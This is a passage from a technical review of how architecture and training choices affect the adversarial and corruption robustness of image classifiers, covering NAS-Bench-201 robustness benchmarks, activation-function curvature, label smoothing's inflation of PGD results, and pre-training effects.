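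The networks all consist of three groups of identical cells in sequence, with a residual block between groups, and differ only in the design of the cell. A cell has four nodes, here called the input, A, B and the output. Each node connects to every later node, which makes six connections. Each connection carries one of five operations: a 1 by 1 convolution, a 3 by 3 convolution, 3 by 3 average pooling, a skip that copies its input unchanged, or "zero", which removes the connection. Each node adds up whatever reaches it.

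This gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible cells, but many of them compute the same thing. For instance, if a skip is the only connection into A, then A is a copy of the input, and a convolution from A is equivalent to one from the input. Removing such duplicates leaves 6,466 networks.

The networks had already been trained for 200 epochs on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16×16-pixel images. Jung and colleagues attacked all 19,398 trained networks with FGSM, PGD, Square Attack and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The last two attacks are part of AutoAttack. They also tested the CIFAR networks on 15 corruptions at five severities.

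The attack budgets start at 0.1/255, low enough to show differences between undefended networks. One network in the dataset classifies 85.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but under PGD its accuracy falls to 58.2% at a budget of 0.5/255, 29.5% at 1/255, 3.4% at 2/255 and zero at 4/255.

Jung and colleagues estimate that a better cell can double robustness without adding weights. They looked at the 408 networks with exactly two 3 by 3 convolutions and no 1 by 1 convolutions, which all have the same number of weights. Average accuracy over all attacks and budgets ranged from 21% to 40%. Their estimate probably overstates the effect on robustness, because the average includes very small budgets, at which accuracy is close to clean accuracy, and the 408 networks may not be equally accurate on clean images.

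Their search experiments come closer to comparing networks at equal clean accuracy. Local search starts from one cell, tries similar cells and moves to a better one if it finds one. When it selected for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the chosen networks averaged 94.65% clean accuracy and 41.17% accuracy under PGD at 1/255. When it selected for accuracy under FGSM at 1/255, they averaged 93.86% clean accuracy and 48.27% under PGD. With the same training recipe, selecting for FGSM accuracy raised PGD accuracy by 7.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. Under APGD, a stronger attack, accuracy rose by 4.4 points, from 18.74% to 23.18%.

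Among the 20 most robust of the 408 equal-sized networks, most placed their two convolutions one after the other, and none had a convolution directly between the input and the output. Jung and colleagues suggest that stacking convolutions helps, but they present this as a first observation rather than a tested rule.

Robustness was also quite specific to the type of noise. A network's rank by accuracy on one corruption mostly did not predict its rank on another. For multi-step attacks, rankings on one dataset were almost unrelated, or even negatively related, to rankings on the other datasets.

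#### Predicting robustness without an attack

Attacking thousands of networks is expensive, so Jung and colleagues tested two cheaper measures. One uses the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the pixel values. For a small change $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx J(x)\,\delta,$$

so a network whose Jacobian has small entries should be hard to disturb. The other measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how sharply the loss curves around an image. They computed both measures on trained networks and on networks with random weights. Only the second version avoids training.

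Both measures predicted the ranking well under FGSM and under other attacks with small budgets. They failed at larger budgets, especially under APGD, which is unsurprising because derivatives describe the network only close to the original image. Many undefended networks also score near zero at large budgets, so there is little difference between them to predict.

### The same cells with adversarial training

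In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the same 6,466 networks adversarially and published the results as NAS-RobBench-201. They trained each network three times on each of the three datasets, using seven-step PGD at 8/255 for 50 epochs. The training took about 107,000 GPU-hours.

They compared their results with Jung and colleagues' using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. This table shows how well different scores on CIFAR-10 predict a network's PGD accuracy after adversarial training. All attacks use a budget of 8/255.

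| Score used for the ranking | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| PGD accuracy, normal training | 0.382 |
| FGSM accuracy, normal training | 0.937 |
| Clean accuracy, normal training | 0.970 |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 0.985 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a network that is robust after normal training may not be robust after adversarial training. The figure of 0.382 is weak evidence for this, because a perturbation of 8/255 is far too large for undefended networks. Nearly all of them score close to zero under PGD, so their order depends mostly on ties and chance. A better test would compare the new results with Jung and colleagues' PGD scores at 0.5/255 or 1/255.

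More surprisingly, clean accuracy after normal training predicts robustness after adversarial training almost perfectly. This is partly because the search space includes very poor networks, such as those whose cells have hardly any convolutions, which do badly on every test. Wu and colleagues found that the clean and robust rankings agree less among the best networks, where the choice matters most.

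Adversarial training also made accuracy on one test a better predictor of accuracy on another. At the highest severity, accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions had a correlation of at least 0.98 with PGD accuracy at 3/255. The clearest exception was reduced contrast, with a correlation of −0.555, but the networks did very badly on this corruption. Rankings were also similar across the three datasets. With normal training, Jung and colleagues had found little agreement between tests or between datasets.

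The ten most robust cells mostly had 3 by 3 convolutions, except on one connection, where a skip worked best. That connection seems to run directly from input to output. The most robust of Jung and colleagues' equal-sized networks also had no convolution there.

Wu and colleagues also studied a training-free measure based on the neural tangent kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x),\, \nabla_\theta f(x') \big\rangle,$$

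which they compute before training. It describes how much a training step on one image would change the output for another. They prove an upper bound on a network's error under attack that depends on this kernel, computed on adversarial images and on images attacked twice. In their benchmark, kernels computed on adversarial images predicted accuracy better than kernels computed on clean ones. The proof assumes extremely wide networks whose weights barely move during training, so it does not fully explain how practical networks behave.

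### Depth and width, with adversarial training

NAS-Bench-201 varies the connections inside a cell but not the number of layers or channels. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied both in WideResNet-34-10, the usual test network for defences on CIFAR-10. Its three stages normally have five blocks each. The researchers gave each stage one, three, five, seven or nine blocks, adversarially trained all 125 combinations at 8/255 and tested them with 20-step PGD.

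Larger networks were not always more robust. Some with more than 80 million weights were less robust than some with 20 million, and networks of about 20 million weights differed in robustness by up to 6 points. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The most robust had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and about half as many weights as the standard network, which ranked 45th.

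Making the last stage narrower worked at least as well as making it shallower. Reducing its width factor from 10 to 4 raised PGD accuracy from about 52% to 55.0% and cut the network to 17 million weights. Removing the stage lowered accuracy by 2 points, so the network still needs some capacity there. Enlarging the whole reshaped network to 68 million weights, four times as many, added only 0.4 points.

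Huang, Wang and colleagues then compared this 68-million-weight network with a standard 66-million-weight WideResNet on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They trained both networks with four adversarial training methods and used the best checkpoint from each run. The new shape gained 0.6 to 1.6 points with each method, a smaller improvement than the PGD results from the original search suggest.

They explain it through the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. For random weights they derive the bound

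$$L \leq \prod_{j=1}^{n} \left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the spread of its weights. A deeper or wider network has a higher bound, so it may be easier to disturb, but adversarial training also needs capacity to fit the harder images.

The bound treats all layers alike, so it does not explain why the last stage is special. It also grows with width only if the spread of the weights stays the same, but common initialization methods reduce the spread in wider layers. The measurements on trained networks are more convincing. Narrowing the last stage lowered the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, but narrowing the first stage did not.

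#### The conflict over the last stage

Tang and colleagues found that a deeper last stage improves robustness, while Huang, Wang and colleagues found that a shallower one does. Their experiments differ in images, number of stages and training. *RobArch* (2023) describes adversarially trained ImageNet networks with four stages. The most robust had more blocks in each successive stage until the last, which had far fewer. The dataset and the number of stages therefore don't seem to explain the conflict. Normal training or the supernets' shared weights could be why a deep last stage helped in RobustART.

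The same experiments show that combining good settings does not always improve robustness further. In RobArch, three changes to a network's width each helped separately, but combining them made the network less robust. Huang, Wang and colleagues combined their five best depth settings with their five best width settings, and none of the 25 networks was more robust than the one with only a narrower last stage.

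#### Deep and narrow networks

Later work found that, after adversarial training, deep and narrow networks are more robust than shallow and wide ones that use the same amount of computation. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks, mainly on CIFAR-10. Their rule for distributing depth and width improved robust accuracy by about 2 points over standard WideResNets with twice as many weights.

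Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, found a similar pattern on ImageNet. They sampled networks with three to six stages and measured their shape by the average ratio of width to depth, leaving out the last stage:

$$r = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{w_1}{d_1} + \frac{w_2}{d_2} + \cdots + \frac{w_{n-1}}{d_{n-1}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of stages, and stage $i$ has $w_i$ channels and $d_i$ blocks. The first three stages of ResNet-50 have 64, 128 and 256 channels and three, four and six blocks, so its ratio is $(21.3 + 32 + 42.7)/3 = 32$. The most robust networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, which makes them much deeper or narrower than ResNet-50. Ratios close to zero made adversarial training unstable.

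### The input stem and the residual block, with adversarial training

Peng and colleagues also changed individual parts of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and tested each version on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One part was the stem, the first layers of the network, which shrink the image before the main stages. ResNet-50's stem reduces the resolution by a factor of four, while a vision transformer cuts the image into separate patches. "Later downsampling" in the table means that half of the ResNet stem's reduction is moved to the first block of the first stage. The attack is ten-step PGD at 4/255.

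| Change to ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| 4 by 4 patches without overlap | 55.40% | 31.68% |
| 4 by 4 patches, one every 2 pixels | 56.58% | 32.83% |
| 4 by 4 patches, one every pixel | 56.72% | 33.20% |
| Later downsampling | 57.08% | 33.08% |
| Stem with 96 channels instead of 64 | 57.29% | 32.06% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation modules | 57.83% | 32.64% |
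| GELU activation | 57.48% | 33.12% |
| SiLU activation | 58.19% | 34.07% |

Separate patches improved on the original stem by 1.1 points. Overlapping patches improved on it further, and the gain grew with the overlap. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend a convolutional stem that shrinks the image gradually. The models compared have about the same number of weights, but closely spaced patches produce many more outputs and so need more computation, which may account for some of the gain.

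Separate patches had looked more useful with normal training. Wang and colleagues' modified ResNets handled natural corruptions much better with 16 by 16 patches. These results do not contradict Peng and colleagues' results, because the two sets of experiments used different kinds of noise, patch sizes and training.

Peng and colleagues applied their design rules together to larger networks and tested the networks with AutoAttack. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 39.78% to 46.26% for ResNet-101. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 65.02% to 66.33% for WideResNet-70-16, which was already trained with a much stronger defence.

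#### Squeeze-and-excitation

Squeeze-and-excitation modules, which reweight channels, have had mixed effects on robustness. They raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points in Peng and colleagues' ResNet-50, but Huang, Lu and colleagues found that they lowered it on CIFAR-10. The dataset alone can't explain the conflict, because the modules also made Mao and colleagues' ResNets less robust on ImageNet.

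Peng and colleagues suspect that the loss in the CIFAR experiments came from the reduction ratio, which sets how strongly the module compresses its summary of the channels. They used a ratio of 4 and say the CIFAR experiments used 16. But when they tried ratios from 2 to 64 in a WideResNet, only those above 32 did worse than no module, so a ratio of 16 should not have caused a loss. The module's position in the block or the training recipe may also matter.

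Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the module helped when they added a skip connection around it. They suggest that the original version suppresses or amplifies some channels too much.

#### The structure of the block

Other changes to the residual block also added up to a substantial gain. Huang, Lu and colleagues started from a very large WideResNet with 267 million weights and kept its size nearly constant. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose in these steps:

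1. The original basic blocks gave 56.78%.
2. Bottleneck blocks gave 57.49%.
3. Splitting the convolutions into parallel groups left it almost unchanged, at 57.50%.
4. Arranging convolutions in a hierarchy, so that some receive the output of others, raised it to 59.48%.
5. Adding the modified squeeze-and-excitation module raised it to 60.48%.

The standard deviation across repeated runs was at most 0.3 points, so the total gain of 3.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance. In smaller networks, basic blocks worked better than plain bottleneck blocks. Moving the activation function before the convolution also helped, especially in basic blocks.

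### Normalisation and activation functions

There is less evidence about normalisation on its own. Wang and colleagues' modified ResNets that did well on natural noise had fewer normalisation layers, but they also had fewer activation layers. With adversarial training, Huang, Lu and colleagues kept the usual batch normalisation in their recommended block. Batch normalisation brings each channel to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset.

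More importantly, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that smooth activation functions worked well in adversarial training only when weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, did not apply to the normalisation layers' learned scales and offsets. Even then, the benefit depended on the dataset and training settings, and they chose ReLU for their own block.

On ImageNet, the benefit of smooth activation functions is clearer. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, GELU added 2.5 points and SiLU added 3.5. Bai and colleagues had earlier found a large gain from GELU in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Letting the network learn the shape of the function brought no further improvement.

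#### How sharply the function bends

ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, while GELU and SiLU bend gradually. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested how sharp the bend should be. They used three related families of functions, one of which is

$$\sigma_\alpha(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is SiLU, also called Swish. As $\alpha$ grows, the curve approaches ReLU. Its second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends, is largest at zero, where it equals $\alpha/2$.

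Yu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 50. Robust accuracy was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, and was lower outside that range. The three families gave almost the same curve up to a value of 15. The best range was the same for a WideResNet, for two other adversarial training methods and for CIFAR-100. The table compares several functions on ResNet-18 with identical training.

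| Activation function | Maximum second derivative | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite at the corner | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Swish, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Swish, $\alpha = 14$ | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

Changing one constant in Swish raised robust accuracy by 6.7 points and also improved clean accuracy. The exact gain is uncertain because Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once and chose the best value from many. But the best versions of all three families scored within 0.3 points of each other, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the gain.

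Properties other than the maximum second derivative must also matter. ELU's maximum is higher than GELU's and closer to the recommended range, yet ELU scores 8.6 points lower. Smoothness does not always help either. Ordinary Swish does worse than ReLU here, although it was the best option in Peng and colleagues' ImageNet test.

Yu and colleagues argue that a function with too gentle a bend limits what the network can express. This is doubtful for networks with batch normalisation, because

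$$\sigma_\alpha(x) = \frac{\sigma_1(\alpha x)}{\alpha}.$$

A network with ordinary Swish could compute the same thing as one with the sharper function by multiplying its learned scales by 14 and adjusting the later weights to match. The difference must therefore arise during training. One possible cause is weight decay, which discourages the large scales that ordinary Swish would need. This would fit Huang, Lu and colleagues' finding that smooth activation functions work better when weight decay is not applied to those scales.

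For functions that bend too sharply, Yu and colleagues offer a different explanation. Let $g_k$ be the derivative of the network's output $f$ with respect to a weight $\theta_k$, and let $y$ be the target output. For a squared-error loss,

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_k^2} = g_k^2 + (f - y)\,\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial \theta_k},$$

and the last term contains the second derivative of the activation function. A sharper bend can therefore make the loss curve more steeply around the final weights, which earlier research associates with poorer results on new images. The measured curvature was indeed lowest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. However, they measured it in normally trained networks, so it is only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

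### Does searching for robust architectures work?

Architecture search automates these choices by testing many candidates and keeping the best. Its benefit depends on how the candidates are trained. With normal training, Jung and colleagues' local search gained 7.1 points under PGD at 1/255 by selecting for robustness instead of clean accuracy. With adversarial training in NAS-RobBench-201, selecting for PGD accuracy instead of clean accuracy raised local search's result under PGD at 8/255 only from 47.8% to 48.1%. The network with the best average robustness in the whole search space scored 48.2%.

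Wu and colleagues also tried faster search methods. Three training-free methods found networks with 47.1% or 47.2% robust accuracy, about the same as a random search that looked up the results of 150 trained networks. A fourth training-free method reached only 37.9%. AdvRush, a method designed to find robust architectures, reached 33.0%.

Small search spaces may exclude the best designs, so *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) searches a much larger one. It evolves both the layers of a network and the connections between them. In each generation it makes four altered copies of the current best network, trains each normally on CIFAR-10 for up to 30 minutes, and keeps the best. Valentim and colleagues avoided adversarial training during the search so that any robustness would come from the architecture. They ran the search five times for 100 generations, starting from NSGA-Net,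 a network from an earlier search for accurate architectures.

Once the candidates are accurate enough, the search ranks them by

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C \cdot A}{C + \beta^2 A}, \qquad \beta = 4,$$

where $C$ is clean accuracy and $A$ is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under FGSM at 8/255. $A$ is the same measure as RobustART's AR. The high value of $\beta$ gives clean accuracy much more weight, to stop the search from choosing networks that are stable but inaccurate.

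Valentim and colleagues then trained the winning network and NSGA-Net ten times each, with the same recipes. The attack results below are also shares of the clean images that each network classified correctly. The attack budgets are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$.

| Training and test | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, clean accuracy | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Normal, FGSM, $\ell_\infty$ | 39.73% | 47.88% |
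| Normal, PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Normal, PGD, $\ell_2$ | 0.28% | 8.69% |
| Adversarial, clean accuracy | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Adversarial, AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| Adversarial, two AutoAttack attacks, $\ell_2$ | 60.79% | 70.98% |

The search improved the score it selected for by 8.2 points, but this gain disappears under PGD with the same budget. With equal adversarial training, the evolved network is 6.7 points worse than NSGA-Net, the network the search started from, even though it has 26.7 million weights and NSGA-Net has 3.4 million. Valentim and colleagues suggest that a network of this size needs a different adversarial training recipe, but they did not test this.

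The $\ell_2$ results are more favourable to NERO-Net. It leads under PGD after normal training and by 10.2 points after adversarial training, although neither the search nor the training used $\ell_2$ attacks. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR image changes each value by only about 2.3/255, so it is probably a milder test for an undefended network than 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The evolved network may therefore have a real advantage against small changes.

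Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM for the search because a stronger attack would have reduced every undefended candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, leaving no differences to select on. A smaller perturbation budget would also have solved this problem. Jung and colleagues' networks still differ clearly in accuracy under PGD, a stronger attack, at a budget of 1/255, so a search could use PGD at that budget and select for robustness that does not depend on the attack being weak.

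## How do ordinary training choices change robustness?

Heavier augmentation and pre-training on more images usually make networks more robust to natural noise, especially transformers trained with a plain recipe. Few ordinary training choices help against adversarial attacks. Label smoothing seems to help, but part of its apparent benefit can come from the attack working badly.

### RobustART's on/off tests

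This table shows the direction of the effects Tang and colleagues report for all 11 of their training techniques except adversarial training. A plus means the technique made the network more robust.

| Technique | Networks tested | Attacks | Natural noise | System noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Four CNNs, ViT-B/16, Mixer-B/16 | − in most cases | + in most cases | − |
| Mixup | Same six | − in most cases | + in most cases | + |
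| ImageNet-21K pre-training | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | − | + | − |
| Dropout | EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV3 | Slight − | Unclear | Unclear |
| Dropout | ViT-B/16, Mixer-B/16 | Slight − | + | + |
| Label smoothing | Four CNNs, ViT-B/16, Mixer-B/16 | + in most cases | Small | Small |
| Weight averaging | Four CNNs | + | Slight − | Not stated |
| Weight averaging | ViT-B/16, Mixer-B/16 | Small | Small | Small |
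| AdamW instead of SGD | ResNet-50, RegNetX | − in most cases | − in most cases | − in most cases |
| AdamW instead of SGD | MobileNetV3, ShuffleNetV2 | + | + | + |
| Distillation, self-supervision, merging of parallel layers | One or two CNNs each | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

AugMix applies several random chains of simple changes to an image and blends the results. It raised ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score from 41.4 to 44.3 and Mixer-B/16's from 26.6 to 40.3. AugMix was designed to improve robustness, so it is close to a defence against natural noise.

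AugMix and Mixup lowered robustness scores under attack, perhaps partly because those scores leave out gains in clean accuracy. The tuned ViT recipe showed a similar drop, most of which disappeared when all images were counted.

Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. It raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet-C score from 29.9 to 40.5.

Weight averaging uses a running average of the weights during training as the final network. At each training step, Tang and colleagues moved the average 0.01% of the way towards the current weights, so the average mainly reflects the last four epochs or so. Under a version of the PGD attack with momentum at 0.5/255, RegNetX-3200M, a CNN, kept 24.2% of its correct answers with averaging and 19.6% without it.

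Training with AdamW instead of SGD had opposite effects on two CNNs. It made ResNet-50 less robust in most tests, but it raised MobileNetV3's score under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6% and its ImageNet-C score from 30.2 to 36.5. MobileNetV3's clean accuracy also rose, from 69.2% to 73.6%, and the two optimisers used very different learning rates. The robustness gains may therefore be mostly due to an SGD recipe that suited this network badly.

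### Does any technique help everywhere?

Tang and colleagues conclude that no "once-for-all" training technique improves robustness for every architecture and every type of noise. AdamW, for example, clearly made ResNet-50 less robust. Pre-training and augmentation helped with natural noise but mostly lowered scores under attack. Label smoothing comes closest to an exception because it had no clear drawback, but it had little effect except under attack.

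The evidence for individual effects is weaker because Tang and colleagues tried most techniques on only two to six networks and apparently trained each version once. Retraining could reverse an effect they call slight, such as the drop in robustness to attacks when dropout is used. They recommend dropout for training transformers but tested it on only one, ViT-B/16.

That transformer was also a weak baseline, probably because it overfitted with the standard recipe. The tuned recipe raised its ImageNet-C score about as much as dropout did, which suggests that dropout mostly made up for the baseline's weakness. Adding dropout to a ViT trained with the tuned recipe would show whether dropout helps any further.

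### Pre-training and self-supervision

In RobustART, pre-training on ImageNet-21K gave the largest gain on natural noise, but only for the transformer, ViT-B/16. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 3.8% to 23.1%, while ResNet-50's rose from 2.1% to 8.1%. ViT-B/16 also had a large gain on ImageNet-C.

This test changed the amount of training as well as the data. Tang and colleagues pre-trained for 100 epochs on 14.2 million images and then fine-tuned for 30 epochs on ImageNet. The pre-trained networks therefore processed about 11 times as many images as the others, counting repeats.

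ARES-Bench covers more networks and also includes MAE, a self-supervised method that trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. MAE used only the ordinary ImageNet images. The last three columns give Liu and colleagues' average over their ten natural test sets.

| Network | Clean accuracy, normal training | Normal training | MAE | ImageNet-21K pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 34.0 | – | 44.6 |
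| ViT-B | 75.8% | 35.8 | 48.1 | 51.9 |
| ViT-L | 75.2% | 35.4 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 46.7 | – | 53.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 49.3 | – | 55.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 51.0 | – | 57.4 |

ViT-L gains 22.0 points from pre-training, while ConvNeXt-L gains 6.4. Without the three sets of ordinary images, the gains are 26.4 and 8.2 points. Swin-B is also a transformer, but it gains only 6.6 points over all ten sets, about the same as ConvNeXt-B. The gain is therefore more closely related to the quality of the baseline than to whether the model is a transformer or a CNN.

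The MAE results also suggest that the baseline is weak. MAE gives ViT-L 18.2 points of the 22.0-point gain without extra images, so better training alone could account for most of it. Larger ViTs benefit from their size with MAE or pre-training but not with normal training, as one would expect if the normal recipe makes them overfit.

For well-trained networks, the benefit of pre-training varies by test set. ConvNeXt-L improves from 41.3% to 59.8% on ImageNet-A but only from 23.9% to 24.9% on Stylized-ImageNet, where ConvNeXt-S loses 2.6 points.

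Self-supervision did little to improve ResNet-50's robustness. Liu and colleagues tested MoCo v3, which trains a network to match altered versions of the same image. The average rose from 34.1 to 34.2, with gains on corruptions and losses on unusual viewpoints. Tang and colleagues also found no clear effect with MoCo v2, an earlier version, on the same architecture.

Under AutoAttack, MoCo v3 made the undefended ResNet-50 more robust, while MAE made ViTs less robust, especially at larger attack budgets. ImageNet-21K pre-training helped ViT but harmed Swin. The ViT result conflicts with RobustART, where pre-training lowered robustness to attack. Different scoring methods may explain part of the conflict. Liu and colleagues' curves count all images, so they include the ten or so points of clean accuracy that pre-training adds to a larger ViT, while RobustART's score excludes that gain.

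### Why label smoothing can mislead PGD

With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ and gives every other class $\alpha/K$. Let $M_i$ be the network's raw score for the correct class minus its score for class $i$. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, show that the training loss is then

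$$L = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_i M_i + \log\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{-M_i}\Big),$$

where the sums run over the wrong classes. The logarithm shrinks as the gaps grow, so without smoothing, training keeps widening them. The first term penalises wide gaps. If all gaps are equal, the loss is lowest at

$$M = \ln\left(\frac{K}{\alpha} - K + 1\right).$$

For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this gap is 4.5 at the usual factor of 0.1 and 0.75 at a factor of 0.9.

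Dividing all of a network's scores by the same number shrinks the gaps between them but leaves every answer unchanged, so smaller gaps alone don't make a network more robust. But training that pulls every image towards the same gap can flatten the scores around each image. Small irregularities then determine the direction of the gradient, and PGD's short steps can get stuck following them even when an adversarial example exists nearby. Larger steps or several starting points make it easier to escape.

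On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues compared a WideResNet-34-10 trained with a smoothing factor of 0.9 to an adversarially trained network at a budget of 8/255. APGD-CE is one of the attacks in AutoAttack. The MultiTargeted attack aims at a different wrong class on each restart, and ODI chooses starting points that give very different scores.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
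| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| APGD-CE | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| ODI, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |

Under 20-step PGD, the smoothed network appears far more robust than the defended one, but ODI reduces the smoothed network's accuracy to almost zero. The PGD results alone give reason to doubt its robustness. Accuracy rose by 10.8 points when PGD took 20 smaller steps instead of 10, although a more careful search should find at least as many errors.

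A factor of 0.9 is extreme, and Fu and colleagues saw a marked effect under PGD only above 0.3. Their experiment therefore shows that label smoothing can inflate a score, but not by how much at RobustART's factor of 0.1. With 1,000 classes, that factor also allows a wider gap of 9.1. Still, RobustART's results show a similar pattern, with most of the Mixer's apparent gain from label smoothing under PGD disappearing under the combined attacks. Some of the benefit at smaller budgets may be real, since Tang and colleagues report gains under most of their attacks.

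The choice of attacks probably also explains an earlier, more favourable result for label smoothing. In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, Goibert (2019) concluded that it generally improves robustness, based on tests with FGSM and three other attacks, all of which rely on gradients. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes the same inflated robustness under PGD when label smoothing is part of adversarial training.

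### Matched comparisons in a larger set of models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) collected 326 published ImageNet models and compared groups that had the same or nearly the same architectures but different training. Each side of the comparisons below has 13 to 25 networks. Every score is relative to clean accuracy, so 1.00 means no loss. The attack score is the geometric mean of the results under FGSM and ten-step PGD at 8/255. The last column covers five sets of drawings, silhouettes and other changes of style.

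| Change in training | Attacks | ImageNet-C | Changes of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs, ImageNet-21K added | 0.14 to 0.15 | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.60 |
| Transformers, ImageNet-21K added | 0.21 to 0.17 | 0.69 to 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Self-supervision, then fine-tuning of all layers | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.58 to 0.73 |
| Self-supervision, then training of the last layer only | 0.20 to 0.10 | 0.66 to 0.61 | 0.58 to 0.59 |
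| A1 recipe, 600 epochs | 0.12 to 0.47 | 0.50 to 0.06 | 0.52 to 0.31 |
| Training on images with text | 0.18 to 0.10 | 0.62 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 1.00 |

The first two rows support RobustART's finding that pre-training helps transformers more than CNNs on natural noise, although the difference is much smaller here. On ImageNet-C, the transformers gain 6 points and the CNNs 4, while RobustART's ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 gained 20.3 and 1.3. The scores are on different scales, and the baselines also differ. Hesse and colleagues' transformers averaged 81% clean accuracy before pre-training, so they had less room to improve. The transformers also lose some robustness to attack, as in RobustART, but that result is significant only at a loose threshold (p < 0.2). The CNNs show no such loss.

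Self-supervision followed by full fine-tuning improves all three scores, though the gain on ImageNet-C is not statistically significant. Hesse and colleagues suggest that larger pre-training datasets partly explain the gains. Their results for ViT-B/16 support this, because MAE on ImageNet alone raised the network's score for changes of style only from 0.56 to 0.58. MAE also raised its attack score from 0.18 to 0.25. Liu and colleagues instead found that MAE made ViTs less robust, and their result is more trustworthy because they used AutoAttack.

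The A1 recipe combines long training, augmentation and an objective that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Its attack score of 0.47 is suspiciously high for undefended networks. Squaring that score gives 0.22, and FGSM can leave at most 100% of correct answers intact, so PGD must have left at least 22% on average. Bai and colleagues' undefended ResNet-50 and DeiT-S both scored zero under AutoAttack at half the attack budget. Hesse and colleagues reach very similar overall conclusions with AutoAttack, so A1 may bring some real benefit, but misleading gradients probably account for much of its score.

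The ImageNet-C score of 0.06 is just as surprising, since it means the A1 networks classify only about 5% of the corrupted images correctly. A measurement error could plausibly explain this score. Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 became more robust to the same corruptions when they trained it with DeiT-S's heavily augmented recipe.

Hesse and colleagues did not test AugMix, Mixup, dropout, weight averaging or AdamW separately, so their comparisons neither confirm nor contradict RobustART's results for those techniques. RobustART's results for distillation have a little more support. Tang and colleagues found no clear effect when a ResNet-18 learned from a ResNet-50, and in Bai and colleagues' experiments the student's robustness also depended on its own architecture.

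### Web-scale pre-training

Some newer models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of images collected from the web. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Despite the title, none of their tests uses gradients. They include ImageNet-C, artistic images and geometric patterns laid over photographs, so most of them are closer to natural noise. The failure rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. For $n$ training images, the best-fitting line is

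$$\text{failure rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} n.$$

A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a failure rate about 3.2 points lower. Even this small difference may not come from data alone, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.59), and a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a failure rate 13.4 points lower.

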